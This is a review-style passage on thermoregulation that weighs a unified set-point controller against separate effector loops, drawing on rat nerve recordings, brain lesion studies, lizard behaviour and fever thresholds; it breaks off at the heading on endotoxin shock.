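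The speed of a temperature change also matters. In a companion review, Mitchell and colleagues explain that skin sensors fire in a burst when the temperature changes, and that this burst ends within seconds or minutes. A response recorded just after the skin cools therefore combines the effect of being cold with the effect of becoming colder. How fast skin temperature changes influences heat production and sweating, but researchers have not yet shown that it influences skin blood flow or panting. If it does not, thermoeffectors differ in their response to the speed of cooling as well as in how they weigh different parts of the body.

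### Four nerve outflows in the rat

Recording from nerves shows what the nervous system is sending to each thermoeffector before the response has had time to change body temperature much. McAllen and colleagues reviewed such recordings from anaesthetised rats, made in their own laboratory under standard conditions. The recordings covered four outflows:

- sympathetic nerves to the blood vessels of the tail, which a rat uses as a radiator
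- sympathetic nerves to blood vessels in the hairy skin of the back
- sympathetic nerves to brown fat between the shoulder blades
- fusimotor fibres to hind limb muscle, which adjust the sensitivity of muscle spindles, the stretch sensors inside muscles

Cooling the skin activated all four effector pathways, but at quite different thresholds. Their relative responsiveness to core temperature was highest for the tail, followed by the back skin, brown fat and the fusimotor fibres.

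In the laboratory's measurements, each degree of core cooling increased the firing of tail fibres by about 2.2 spikes per second, and each degree of trunk skin cooling increased it by about 0.3. If the two effects simply add, core temperature has a weight of 2.2 / (2.2 + 0.3), or 0.88. Werner's equation for blood flow in rabbit ears gives a similar weight of 0.84.

The muscle fibres behaved very differently. In *Reflex activation of rat fusimotor neurons by body surface cooling* (2006), Tanaka, Owens and colleagues ran water through a jacket around the trunk and recorded from the nerve to the gastrocnemius, a calf muscle. Activity appeared when trunk skin temperature fell below 36.0 ± 0.7 °C.

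The researchers then tested which fibres they were recording. The activity continued after they gave hexamethonium, a drug that blocks sympathetic transmission, so it did not come from sympathetic fibres to the muscle's blood vessels. The muscle did not move or show electrical activity, so ordinary motor fibres were not making it contract. When the researchers held the muscle at a constant stretch, cooling increased the firing of its sensory fibres, as activity in fusimotor fibres to the muscle spindles would.

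This activity stopped when the skin warmed up again. Tanaka and colleagues also found that a low core temperature alone had no effect.

In anaesthetised rats, cooling the skin increased heat production in brown fat without lowering rectal or brain temperature. Cooling the preoptic area by about 1 to 4 °C also increased it, even when the experimenters kept skin and core temperature between 36 and 39 °C.

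### What the recordings rule out

Differences in the thermoeffectors' sensitivity to core and skin temperature are more informative than differences in their thresholds. Different thresholds alone do not count against a unified controller, which can give each effector its own dead band.

If one integrated temperature drove both the tail and the muscle fibres, core and skin temperature would have the same relative influence on each. In the tail, cooling the core by 1 °C has the same effect as cooling the trunk skin by about 7 °C. So if a 3.5 °C fall in skin temperature were enough to activate the muscle fibres, a fall of about 0.5 °C in the core should be enough too. A larger dead band would delay the response to both kinds of cooling, but it could not remove the response to only one of them. The muscle fibres do not respond to core cooling alone, which therefore contradicts the simple unified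 controller.

The comparison is limited because the figures for the tail and the muscle come from different experiments, and the calculation assumes that core and skin signals add. A more complicated controller could also fit the results, such as one that sends a single error signal to all four outflows but has an extra connection that blocks the signal to the muscle unless the skin is cold. But at least part of the control would then be specific to one thermoeffector, which the simple version rules out.

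McAllen's laboratory recorded the nerves supplying the tail and the back skin simultaneously in the same rats, with nine animals in the main series. This is a stronger design than comparing separate groups because both nerves are recorded under the same anaesthetic, skin temperature and core temperature. The animal's general condition therefore cannot explain a difference between the nerves at a given moment.

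McAllen and colleagues conclude, from these recordings and other evidence, that the four outflows have separate nerve pathways, each regulated by its own temperature sensors in the brain. The recordings support separate pathways better than separate sensors, because a single group of sensors that connected strongly to one pathway and weakly to another would produce the same pattern in the nerves leaving the spinal cord.

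One thermoeffector may also have several thresholds. Gilbey and Mahendran (2006), in *Rat tail artery*, compared single nerve fibres with the population that supplies the whole tail. They found that warming of less than 0.5 °C silenced a single fibre, but the population fell silent over a range of about 2 °C. They suggest that blood flow to different regions of the tail, such as the base and the tip, switches on and off at different temperatures. This resembles the many switches in Kobayashi's model. It also complicates the idea of one loop per thermoeffector, since the tail's circulation may contain several.

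### Silencing the medullary raphe

Despite their differences, all four outflows depended on the medullary raphe, a small strip of cells along the midline of the lower brainstem. When experimenters inhibited neurons there, nerve activity stopped in all four.

The conference abstract *Caudal Raphe Neurons and Thermoregulatory Efferent Control* describes one of these experiments. The researchers briefly ran cold water through a jacket around each rat's shaved trunk, cooling the skin by 2–10 °C from a starting temperature of 35–40 °C. Repeating this also lowered core temperature. Skin cooling and core cooling independently activated the tail nerves. In six rats, injecting 200 nanolitres of glycine, an amino acid that inhibits neurons, into the raphe completely blocked both responses.

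Stimulating the region's neurons strongly activated tail fibres but had little effect on the nerve to the kidney, so the region does not control sympathetic nerves in general.

Inhibiting the raphe with glycine silences all four outflows. Either a single controller or four separate groups of neurons lying close together could explain this, because glycine, like a thermode, affects all the susceptible cells it reaches. The outflows' different responses to core and skin temperature favour separate groups, since a controller that sent the same error signal to all four could not produce them. The injections do not show whether separate groups would interact.

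### Anaesthesia and species

The rats were anaesthetised, with urethane in the fusimotor experiments. Anaesthetics can change thresholds and gains, so the temperatures at which these nerves became active may not apply to an awake rat. An anaesthetised rat also cannot move to a warmer place, so these experiments could not measure behaviour.

The different core and skin weights are harder to explain as an effect of the drug. If the drug acted on the sensors or on a shared controller, it would change the common signal in the same way for every outflow. If it acted after the controller, it could change how strongly an outflow responded to the common signal, but not the proportions of core and skin within that signal. To produce different proportions, the drug would have to affect core and skin signals differently on their way to different outflows, which is possible only if those signals already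 reach the outflows by separate paths.

The exact figures do not transfer well between species. Mitchell and colleagues report that core temperature generally has more weight in larger mammals than in smaller ones. In small mammals, almost all the core signal comes from the hypothalamus, whereas in goats about half comes from the trunk. Some birds lack the hypothalamic temperature sensitivity of mammals and rely on sensors elsewhere in the core. The effectors also differ, since people have no equivalent of a rat's tail and rats do not cool themselves by sweating. The recordings therefore make separate weighting plausible in humans, but human experiments are needed to establish it.

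### Core and skin weights in humans

In humans, skin temperature strongly influences behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues report that the weight of core temperature is closer to zero for thermoregulatory behaviour than for other thermoeffectors. Sweating depends more on core temperature than on skin temperature. This division is useful because a person who moves into the shade as soon as their skin warms may not need to sweat.

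Sweating and skin blood flow also show that effectors can share some parts and still be controlled separately. In humans they share sympathetic nerves, but in Werner's model each has its own control element.

The weights are approximations. Some researchers think that core and skin signals multiply instead of adding. If so, the effect of cooling the skin depends on how warm the core is, and no single weight describes the response. The weights are also of little use for estimating how much heat the body contains, because calorimetry has shown that core and skin temperature can both fall while the average temperature of the body's tissues is rising.

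Some areas of skin also matter more than others. Heating a ram's scrotum can lower its core temperature by several degrees, but heating an equal area of skin on its trunk does not. A formula that uses one average skin temperature could not predict this difference. Mitchell and colleagues consider it an open question why negative feedback fails to correct the fall in core temperature.

Some responses begin without any change in temperature. When people resting in a warm place began to exercise, they sweated more within 1.5 seconds, too soon for temperature sensors to have caused the increase. A clamp measures how temperature affects a thermoeffector, so an investigator who attributes every change in sweating to temperature will misjudge the gain during exercise.

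### Thresholds in people and lizards

As human body temperature rises, behaviour probably starts before sweating, as vasodilation does. Mitchell and colleagues expect the thresholds for behaviour in the heat to be well below the sweating threshold. Any threshold expressed as a core temperature holds only for a stated skin temperature.

In the cold, people produce extra heat before they shiver. In one experiment, volunteers sat in a room at about 19 °C wearing a water-cooled vest. The vest started at 16.6 °C, and the researchers cooled it by about 1.4 °C every ten minutes. Shivering began after 94 minutes on average, but energy use had risen before a third of that time had passed. The experiment shows the order of the two responses but doesn't establish a threshold temperature for either. The time to shivering also varied considerably between people.

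Lizards offer a simpler case, because they regulate body temperature mainly by moving. Researchers often study them in a shuttle box, which has a hot chamber and a cool one. In the late 1970s, Barber and Crawford described the lizard's movements between chambers with two thresholds. The lizard leaves the hot chamber when its body temperature rises to the upper threshold and leaves the cool one when it falls to the lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, it has no need to move. The physiologist James Heath had already explained that this gap is useful because a lizard that entered and left the shade at the same temperature would do little except move back and forth.

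The body temperatures of such a lizard usually cluster around a value between the thresholds. Some researchers interpret this value as its preferred temperature, but the clustering can occur even if the lizard has no such preference. The thresholds vary somewhat from one occasion to the next, so temperatures near either threshold often make the lizard move, whereas those in the middle seldom do. Heath also showed that the temperatures of beer cans in a sunny place can cluster around a value.

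Hertz, Huey and Stevenson applied the idea of two limits to *Anolis* lizards in 1993. They used records of lizards that could choose their position along a two-metre strip heated at one end. The middle half of each animal's body temperatures spanned, on average, 29.6–31.6 °C for *Anolis cooki* and 24.3–26.1 °C for *Anolis gundlachi*. They called this a set-point range, though they derived the limits from where the lizards spent their time, not the temperatures at which they turned around. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the limits should still be close to the true thresholds, since a small lizard produces so little heat that its load error is tiny.

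Lizards have other thermoeffectors with thresholds of their own. In 17 species from arid parts of the United States, panting began at body temperatures between 39.1 and 44.3 °C, depending on the species. Horned lizards burrowed to regulate their temperature when it was between the thresholds for seeking and avoiding heat, so they were not indifferent to temperature in that range. In the large desert lizard *Sauromalus ater*, warming the hypothalamus caused panting only when the rest of the core was above 38 °C. That result is hard to reconcile with a fixed weighted mean, in which extra warmth in the hypothalamus should make up for a cooler trunk.

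The two thresholds for shuttling show that an animal can keep its temperature within a narrow range, and appear to have a favourite value, without steering towards any particular temperature. A lizard could have two controllers or a single controller with a dead band, because both would produce the same movements.

### When hypothalamic temperature changes without a response

Some mammals can cool the brain separately from the rest of the body. The hypothalamus is normally a few tenths of a degree warmer than the arterial blood on its way to the brain. During selective brain cooling, which C. Richard Taylor discovered in the 1960s, the hypothalamus becomes cooler than that blood, while other deep temperatures can stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that hypothalamic temperature cannot be the only regulated temperature, because it can vary while an animal's heat gain and heat loss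 are in balance.

Mitchell and colleagues describe selective brain cooling as a way of adjusting evaporative cooling, whereas Taylor and many later researchers thought it protected the brain from heat during exercise. The hypothalamus helps drive panting and sweating, so cooling it weakens that drive and saves water, even though the trunk is still hot. If an animal can change its hypothalamic temperature this way, physiologists cannot treat that temperature simply as a reading of the body's thermal state.

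The unrestrained pigs that did not respond to 1 °C drifts in hypothalamic temperature are harder to explain. Giving the hypothalamus a smaller weight is not enough by itself to explain them. A thermode heats or cools only one region, but a natural drift may change the temperature of much of the core. If so, the drift should have caused a stronger response than the thermode, unless skin temperature changed in the opposite direction.

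The speed of the change could be part of the answer. When experimenters rapidly heated the hypothalamic area of awake rats, the tail vessels widened within 45 seconds, and the animals groomed and stretched out within a minute. Mitchell and colleagues presume that the hypothalamus had not yet reached the thresholds for these responses. If sensors there react to rapid warming, a fast experimental change could have an effect that a slow drift does not. But direct recordings have not shown this sensitivity in the brain's temperature sensors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the surrounding tissue may have warmed too slowly in those recordings to reveal it.

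The pigs' thresholds might also have moved with their temperature, for example as the animals became more or less alert. This could happen with either a unified controller or separate loops. Testing it would require measuring the thresholds repeatedly during the drift, for instance by briefly heating the hypothalamus and recording the temperature at which each response begins.

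## Lesions and nerve pathways: what survives damage to the hypothalamus

Clamps and nerve recordings measure what drives each thermoeffector while the nervous system is intact. Lesions, which are deliberate damage to part of the brain, show which responses an animal can still make without that part. The preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, is the main candidate for the site of a unified controller. If it held the only controller, a rat without it should lose all its defences against heat and cold.

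### Behaviour after preoptic damage

Almeida, Steiner and colleagues (2006), in *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, used an electric current to destroy the preoptic area on both sides of the brain in rats. They then confined the animals, which therefore had to rely mostly on autonomic responses. The lesioned rats could not hold their body temperature steady during two hours at 17 °C. At 28 °C, they overheated so badly that the researchers cut the exposure from two hours to one to prevent heat stroke.

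The researchers also put rats in a thermogradient, a long enclosure with a warm end and a cool end, where the animals could choose their own air temperature. They tested six stimuli:

- exposure to cold
- exposure to heat
- menthol, which activates a cold receptor
- resiniferatoxin, which activates a warmth receptor
- a low dose of bacterial endotoxin, which makes normal rats seek warmth
- a dose of endotoxin 500 times larger, which causes shock and makes normal rats seek cold

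In all six tests, preoptic lesions had no detectable effect on the temperature the rats chose when they could move around, although the same lesions had left them barely able to regulate their body temperature in a fixed environment.

Almeida and colleagues attribute the difference to the sensors involved. A rat leaves a hot place because its skin has warmed, usually before its core has, so it may not need the temperature sensors in the preoptic area. Autonomic responses use energy or water and often start only when core temperature begins to change.

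Earlier researchers used levers to study behaviour. Weiss and Laties (1961) taught rats in a cold chamber to press a lever for short bursts of heat from an infrared lamp. Between 1968 and 1970, Lipton studied escape from heat in rats with preoptic lesions, Carlisle studied such rats' behaviour in the cold, and Satinoff and Rutstein studied behaviour after anterior hypothalamic lesions. Almeida and colleagues, summarising the research on mammals, write that animals with preoptic lesions still press levers for warming or cooling. Lever pressing is more informative than walking along a gradient because no inborn reflex connects a lever with warmth, so the animal has to learn the connection and use it when it is cold or hot.

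Hypothalamic damage does impair some behaviour. In one experiment, researchers damaged the tissue around the front of the third ventricle in rats, including part of the preoptic area. They then used a heat lamp to raise the rats' core temperature by 0.03 °C a minute for 90 minutes, or about 2.7 °C in total. The lesioned rats made fewer escape jumps and stretched out less often, but they groomed as much as before. Because core temperature rose so much, sensors deep in the brain may have mattered more than they do when a rat can walk away from the heat. Yahiro, Kataoka and colleagues still called the preoptic area's role in behaviour controversial in their 2017 paper, *The lateral parabrachial nucleus, but not the thalamus, mediates thermosensory pathways*.

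The preoptic area can also influence a behaviour that does not require it. Lipton's *Temperature discrimination, behavioral thermoregulation and related measures in the rat* describes rats that sat under a 500 W heat source and could press a lever to escape the heat and get a draught of air. In six of seven animals, warming the preoptic region with a thermode increased the time they spent escaping, and cooling it reduced that time. Thermodes in the medulla and pons of the lower brainstem had similar effects. Some rats changed their behaviour within one or two minutes. In one rat with a temperature sensor in the preoptic region, heating and cooling the lower brainstem did not consistently change preoptic temperature, so the brainstem effect probably did not come from heat spreading to that region.

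Thermoregulatory behaviour therefore has several sources of temperature information, including the skin, the preoptic area and the lower brainstem. Losing one of them does not necessarily stop the behaviour.

### Different sensors for grooming, moving and stretching out

Even different behavioural responses to heat depend on different parts of the brain. A hot rat may spread saliva on its fur, move about looking for a cooler place, or lie stretched out, which exposes more of its surface to the air. Warren Roberts had located five areas of the rat brain where local warming triggers one of these behaviours. Roberts and Martin damaged each area and tested the animals in hot air in *Effects of lesions in central thermosensitive areas on thermoregulatory responses in rat* (1977).

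| Lesioned area | Behaviour that local warming triggers | Effect of the lesion in hot air |
|---|---|---|
| Preoptic area and anterior hypothalamus | Stretching out | Much less stretching, or none; no effect on moving about, grooming or tail vasodilation |
| Posterior hypothalamus | Grooming | No significant effect |
| Septum | Moving about | No significant effect |
| Medial midbrain | Moving about | Less stretching |
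| Dorsomedial medulla | Moving about | No significant effect |

Only stretching out depended heavily on one area. Roberts and Martin suggested that the midbrain lesions reduced it by cutting the route from the preoptic sensors to the muscles. The other responses seemed to draw on sensors in the skin and at several sites in the brain. Roberts and Martin concluded that the results fit "specific paths from sensors to separate response mechanisms", where several inputs may add up, better than a single integrator with one output.

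Tail vasodilation survived preoptic lesions, yet Almeida and colleagues later found that such lesions left rats unable to defend themselves autonomically. Both findings may be right, because Almeida and colleagues judged autonomic defence by body temperature. A rise in body temperature shows that the total response was inadequate, but not which thermoeffectors failed. A rat can overheat while its tail vessels widen normally if its other responses are too weak to compensate. The lesions may also have differed in size.

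Lipton found that rats with damage to the posterior hypothalamus, by contrast, could maintain their temperature in the heat but not in the cold. They worked for more warmth in the cold than before the damage, and their escape from heat did not change. Warming or cooling this region, which textbooks called the heat production centre, had no systematic effect on heat escape. Lipton therefore thought the lesions had probably cut nerve tracts passing through the region to the heat-producing effectors.

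He attributed the extra lever pressing to the rats' lower body temperature, which is how one response would make up for another in the model of separate loops.

Almeida and colleagues found that rats with electrolytic lesions in the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, defended their temperature normally at 17 and 28 °C but sought cold much less after the large dose of endotoxin. Preoptic damage had the opposite effect, impairing autonomic defence and sparing cold-seeking. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is stronger evidence for separate pathways than either result alone, because behaviour might survive preoptic damage just by being more resistant to damage than the autonomic responses.

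The paraventricular lesions did not stop the rats from seeking cold in response to heat or resiniferatoxin. The rats' movement towards the cool end of the enclosure is much the same in each case, so part of the pathway must depend on what triggers the behaviour. A model with one fixed circuit per thermoeffector is therefore too simple.

### Shivering without the hypothalamus

Surgeons can also disconnect the hypothalamus from the lower nervous system entirely, by cutting through the brainstem to produce a decerebrate animal or through the spinal cord to produce a spinal animal. After a spinal cut, no command from the brain can reach the muscles below it. Satinoff cites work on the thermoregulatory responses of decerebrate and spinal cats, including a 1978 paper by Herdman on the recovery of shivering in spinal cats. In 1965, Simon, Rautenberg and Jessen induced shivering in unanaesthetised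 dogs by cooling only the inside of the vertebral canal, which contains the spinal cord.

If shivering can return below a complete cut through the spinal cord, the cord must contain enough circuitry to produce it. The hypothalamus may still play a large part in normal shivering, because a response that survives the cut may start too late, or be too weak, to keep the body warm.

Satinoff proposed a model in 1978 to account for both facts. In it, each thermoregulatory response has its own integrator, a network that combines the temperature signals relevant to that response. These integrators exist at many levels of the nervous system, from the spinal cord to the hypothalamus. The lower levels can produce crude responses, and the higher levels adjust them to begin closer to normal body temperature.

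The constructed example of an imaginary adult shows what losing the higher level could do. With a shivering threshold of 36.5 °C, body temperature in air at 11 °C settles at 36.27 °C. Suppose that without the hypothalamus, the spinal cord starts to shiver only below 34 °C, with the same gain. The heat balance is then

80 + 200 (34 − T) = 5 (T − 11)

and body temperature settles at 33.83 °C. Shivering still works, but it protects a temperature almost 2.5 °C lower. An experimenter who ended the test when the body had cooled to 35 °C would have recorded no shivering and might have concluded that the lesion had abolished it.

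In Satinoff's hierarchical model, the hypothalamus can adjust several loops together, which no higher structure would do if the loops were fully autonomous. Damage to the hypothalamus may therefore disturb many responses at once, even though each has its own integrator. The model fits a broad loss of precision better than full autonomy does, but it is also harder to refute, because it allows a lesion to affect one response or many, depending on the level and site of the damage. To test it, researchers would have to measure the threshold and gain of each response before and after a cut, and find the same response intact at a lower level.

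### Responses that evolved one at a time

Satinoff also gave an evolutionary reason to expect many integrators. Mammals did not acquire all their thermoregulatory responses at once. Many responses use organs that already had another function. Shivering, for example, uses the muscles that move the body. Each organ could evolve a connection to temperature sensors when that became useful, without a controller for the whole set already in place.

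McAllen and colleagues make a similar argument and contrast this history with how an engineer would design the system. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure*, a 2022 paper on brain evolution, presents this history as a hypothesis about cold defence. It proposes that each added layer makes control more robust and that no layer uses a common measure of body temperature.

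Lizards, which regulate their temperature mainly by moving, also seem to use temperature sensors in the preoptic region. In *Regulation of body temperature in the blue-tongued lizard* (1967), lizards moved back and forth between compartments at 15 and 45 °C, keeping their body and brain temperatures between 30 and 37 °C. When thermodes across the preoptic region heated the brainstem there to 41 °C, the lizards left the hot compartment at a body temperature 1–2 °C lower than usual. Cooling it to 25 °C delayed their exit.

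If mammals and lizards inherited preoptic temperature sensitivity from a common ancestor, that sensitivity is older than sweating or brown fat. Later responses could have used the sensors that already guided behaviour. This would explain why mammalian loops share parts without having a common controller. But a unified controller could have evolved later, so the order in which responses evolved cannot show how they work now.

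### From the preoptic area to the effectors

In the rat, the loops that control skin blood vessels, brown fat and the muscles that shiver share a starting point. In his 2007 review, Romanovsky traced all three pathways back to the warm-sensitive neurons of the preoptic area. Kanosue and his colleagues showed that these neurons control both kinds of defence, triggering heat defence by firing faster and cold defence by firing more slowly. Physiologists had long assumed that warm-sensitive neurons and the rarer cold-sensitive ones had equal and opposite roles.

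The pathways are largely inhibitory, which explains how slower firing can start a response. For brown fat, the main steps are:

1. The core cools, and the warm-sensitive preoptic neurons fire more slowly.
2. Neurons further along the pathway, including some in the dorsomedial hypothalamus, receive less inhibition and become more active.
3. Their activity drives cells in the medullary raphe and the area beside it.
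4. These cells drive sympathetic neurons in the spinal cord.
5. The spinal neurons activate sympathetic ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the cord, whose fibres make the brown fat produce heat.

This arrangement may explain why Almeida and colleagues' rats with preoptic lesions had a slightly raised body temperature before any test. Destroying neurons that restrain heat production should make the body produce more heat.

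The route to the skin vessels differs slightly, and the route for shivering differs much more. Preoptic signals for shivering pass through the posterior hypothalamus and the midbrain, whose fibres run down the spinal cord to the motor neurons of the muscles.

| Stage | Skin vessels | Brown fat | Shivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Warm-sensitive preoptic neurons | Warm-sensitive preoptic neurons | Warm-sensitive preoptic neurons |
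| Intermediate stations | Hypothalamus and midbrain, possibly pons | Hypothalamus and midbrain, possibly pons | Posterior hypothalamus, then midbrain |
| Medulla | Raphe and adjoining area | Raphe and adjoining area | Raphe and adjoining area, alongside direct midbrain fibres |
| Spinal cord | Sympathetic neurons | Sympathetic neurons | Motor neurons, including those that adjust muscle spindles |
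| Last stage | Sympathetic nerves to the vessels | Sympathetic nerves to the fat | Motor nerves to skeletal muscle |

Two pathways through the same region do not necessarily use the same cells. For example, in *Cold-Induced Thermogenesis and Inflammation-Associated Cold-Seeking Behavior*, Wanner, Almeida and colleagues (2017) found that large lesions of the dorsomedial hypothalamus made rats colder in cold air, when they had to rely on autonomic defenses. After a shock-inducing dose of endotoxin, when the rats could choose their surroundings, the same lesions kept them warmer. The researchers first suspected that a single site switched the animal between warming and cooling.

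They then made small lesions in different parts of the region and mapped the effects. Damage in the dorsal hypothalamic area, near the top, had the greatest effect on heat production in the cold, and damage at the lower border of the dorsomedial nucleus had the greatest effect on cold-seeking in shock. The large lesions had destroyed both of these neighbouring sites, which made them look like a single switch.

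The more important question is whether the preoptic area is divided in a similar way, because all three pathways start there. Tracing the pathways to "warm-sensitive preoptic neurons" does not show whether each cell connects to every effector or whether neighbouring cells have different targets. The lesions made by Almeida and colleagues were too large to distinguish these possibilities. Doing so would require experiments that activate or silence cells according to their targets while measuring several thermoeffectors at once.

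### Whether loops with shared parts are independent

Critics can reasonably object that the loops share too many parts to be independent. Skin signals start to merge in the spinal cord, where a single neuron may receive input from many sensory fibres. According to *Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels*, responses to changes in core temperature and responses that anticipate those changes also share sensors in the skin and other outer tissues. The pathways meet again in the preoptic area and the raphe. When McAllen's laboratory inhibited neurons in these regions in rats, all four of the nerve outflows it recorded fell silent.

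The strength of the objection depends on what "independent" means. It could mean that the loops are anatomically separate, that their thresholds can change separately, or that they have no common error signal.

The loops are only partly separate anatomically. They differ in their final nerves and some of their central stations, but there is strong evidence that they share sensors and regions. Romanovsky, and Wanner and colleagues, call the loops only "relatively" independent.

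Shared neurons do not prevent thresholds from changing separately. Suppose that, in a constructed example, one group of warm-sensitive neurons fires at

F = 10 + 2 (T − 37)

spikes per second. Skin vessels narrow when F falls below 9.6, which happens at 36.8 °C. Brown fat starts producing heat when F falls below 9, at 36.5 °C. If a chemical slows the neurons by 1 spike per second at every temperature, both thresholds rise by 0.5 °C. If something changes only the brown fat pathway, so that it responds when F falls below 8, its threshold drops to 36.0 °C and the other stays where it was. The same anatomy thus allows thresholds to move together or separately. Romanovsky considers the evidence clear that they often move separately.

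But in this example both effectors depend only on a common signal, F, and an engineer could call F − 10 the error. The separate thresholds would then be dead bands in a unified controller. If all thermoeffectors worked like this, the critics would be right about the error signal, even though each threshold could move by itself.

Two pathways with no neurons in common could each calculate the same weighted mean of core and skin temperature and compare it with the same value. Both would then respond to the same error, yet a lesion could destroy one and spare the other. A lesion that abolishes one response but not another therefore cannot, by itself, rule out a common error.

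The best evidence against a single error signal shared by all effectors is still the recordings from rats, in which the nerves to the tail and to the muscle spindles responded to different combinations of core and skin temperature. The lesion experiments also show that a rat's drive to choose a warmer place does not have to come from the preoptic area. Roberts and Martin also found differences between behaviours.

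These findings make it unlikely that a single error signal controls all thermoeffectors. Smaller groups of effectors may still share a signal, particularly among the autonomic responses. The evidence is more direct for separately adjustable thresholds and weakest for complete anatomical separation.

### When damage abolishes every response

Yahiro and colleagues eliminated behavioural responses to heat and cold by interfering with the lateral parabrachial nucleus, a group of brainstem cells that relays temperature signals from the skin to the preoptic area. They did this without touching any proposed comparator, so the loss of such responses after a lesion does not prove that the lesion destroyed a set point.

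Rats could move freely for 20 minutes between a floor plate at a comfortable 28 °C and another at either 38 or 15 °C. Normal rats strongly preferred the 28 °C plate. After muscimol, a drug that inhibits nerve cells, silenced their parabrachial neurons, the rats no longer avoided heat or cold. They still walked back and forth normally, and they spent more than half of the heat test on the 38 °C plate. In a separate test on the hot plate, the rats' brain temperature peaked at about 38.5 °C after muscimol but stayed below 38.0 °C after an injection of salt water.

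The researchers also destroyed the part of the thalamus that passes skin temperature signals to the cortex. The cortex then stopped responding to changes in skin temperature, but the rats avoided heat and cold as well as before. The signals needed for the behaviour must therefore have taken another route.

The nucleus contains separate but neighboring groups of neurons for warm and cool signals from the skin. Muscimol probably spread to both groups, which would explain why the rats stopped avoiding either plate. In earlier experiments, silencing the nucleus also stopped autonomic responses to warming and cooling of the skin, but it did not stop heat production when the researchers stimulated the preoptic area with a fever-causing substance. The later part of the pathway still worked, so silencing the nucleus had cut off its input from the skin.

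Body temperature alone does not show which part of the system a lesion destroyed, because an animal without working thermoeffectors cools or overheats in the same way whether the damage was to a comparator, a sensory relay or the nerve fibres leading to the effectors.

Electrolytic lesions are also hard to interpret because they destroy fibres passing through an area as well as the cells in it. To separate the two effects, Almeida and colleagues used ibotenic acid, which kills cell bodies but spares passing fibres. In the dorsomedial hypothalamus, the acid stopped rats in shock from seeking cold, as electrolytic lesions had. Electrolytic lesions of the paraventricular nucleus had also stopped cold-seeking, but the acid did not, so those lesions had probably worked by cutting passing fibres.

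A response may also disappear after a cut because the cut leaves tonic, or continuous, inhibition in place, even though the circuits for the response are intact. Satinoff cites a 1979 paper by Liu on such inhibition of thermoregulation in decerebrate monkeys.

To prove that a lesion removed a set point, an experimenter would need to show that temperature signals still reached the damaged area and that the pathways leaving it still worked. They would also need independent evidence that the area had contained a reference signal and compared it with body temperature.

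## When thresholds move together and when they move apart: fever, shock, torpor and daily rhythm

Fever is the observation that a set point explains best. A person developing a fever shivers, turns pale as the skin vessels narrow, and asks for another blanket, although their temperature is already above normal. Imeri contrasts this patient with a marathon runner, who may be just as hot but sweats heavily. The runner's muscles make heat faster than the body can lose it, so the defences against heat are fully active. In the patient, those defences are off and the defences against cold are on.

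A single raised set point accounts for all of a patient's responses in fever. With separate loops, something must raise every threshold at about the same time. If thresholds always moved together like this, a single controller would be the simpler explanation.

### Thresholds during fever

Vybíral and Veselá (1994), in *Can Haloperidol Disguise Fever?*, measured thresholds in rabbits by cooling the intestine, which lowers core temperature but has relatively little effect on the skin. Every three minutes they recorded oxygen consumption, which reflects heat production, and the temperature of the ear skin, which falls when the ear vessels narrow, and they plotted both against hypothalamic temperature. They cooled the rabbits first in their normal state and again after injecting bacterial endotoxin to cause a fever.

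Like others before them, Vybíral and Veselá distinguished two phases of fever in rabbits. For about the first 100 minutes, the thresholds for heat production, panting and skin vasodilation all rise. Later, the shivering threshold falls while the vasodilation threshold stays high. Garami, Steiner and Romanovsky, in *Fever and hypothermia in systemic inflammation*, write that the thresholds for heat production and vasodilation rise equally at first, and that the threshold for heat production later falls by several degrees.

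A raised set point describes the early phase well, but no single value fits the late phase, because the skin vessels respond as if the set point were still high while heat production responds as if it had dropped. The interthreshold zone is wide, and within it the animal's temperature depends on its surroundings and on where it chooses to be. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* classes this as a poikilothermic state, after animals whose body temperature varies with their environment.

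Vybíral and Veselá also injected some of the feverish rabbits with haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug. In early fever it lowered both thresholds, but lowered the one for heat production more. In late fever it slightly lowered the threshold for the skin vessels and had no effect on the one for heat production, which was already low. The same dose therefore widened the gap between the thresholds in early fever and narrowed it in late fever. A drug that changed only a common set point would not have changed the gap. But haloperidol may act at several places. It had no effect or caused slight warming when injected directly into the hypothalamus of healthy rabbits.

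The order in which responses change during a fever is less informative, because a moving set point and a shared influence on separate loops would both produce the same order. Garami and colleagues describe a rabbit that received endotoxin at a comfortable air temperature. It stopped panting, then its ear vessels narrowed, and then its heat production rose. As the fever ended, the responses reversed in the opposite order. If every threshold rises gradually, the panting threshold rises above body temperature first, then the threshold for the skin vessels, and last the threshold for heat production.

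### How prostaglandin E2 causes fever

The influence behind the early phase is largely a single substance, prostaglandin E2, a fatty molecule that cells use as a short-range messenger. Garami and colleagues trace its action in rodents roughly as follows:

1. Immune cells in the liver and lungs detect endotoxin and release prostaglandin E2 into the blood.
2. The prostaglandin enters the brain. Later in the fever, cells at the barrier between blood and brain make more of it.
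3. It binds to EP3 receptors on warm-sensitive preoptic neurons.
4. These neurons fire more slowly, which increases heat production and narrows the skin vessels, as it does when the core cools.

*Neural Mechanisms of Inflammation-Induced Fever* gives two reasons for thinking that prostaglandin E2 causes fever mainly by acting in the preoptic area. This is the part of the brain most sensitive to its fever-causing effect. Also, when researchers restored prostaglandin production there in animals that could not otherwise develop a fever, endotoxin changed their temperature again.

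According to Garami and colleagues, the preoptic neurons that prostaglandin E2 inhibits belong to two populations, one controlling brown fat and the other the skin vessels. If so, the preoptic area is at least partly divided by effector, and prostaglandin E2 raises two thresholds by acting on two sets of cells. The fact that one molecule raises both thresholds by acting on one small region therefore need not imply a single set point.

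Prostaglandin E2 may change behaviour through a third set of neurons. *Vertebrate behavioral thermoregulation* describes preoptic neurons, identified by Osterhout and colleagues, that become more active when prostaglandin E2 binds to a different receptor, EP2. They inhibit warm-sensitive neurons whose activity can make an animal seek cold, which could be one way a sick animal comes to prefer warmth. The EP2 neurons also affect how much the animal eats.

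However, the preoptic area is not essential for fever. Almeida and colleagues found that rats with preoptic lesions still ran a normal fever when they could seek warmth. Osterhout's neurons may contribute to warmth-seeking in intact animals, but rats can seek warmth without them. Garami and colleagues cite similar results in squirrel monkeys and rabbits, and conclude that fever-causing substances must also have targets outside the preoptic area.

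### Endotoxin shock

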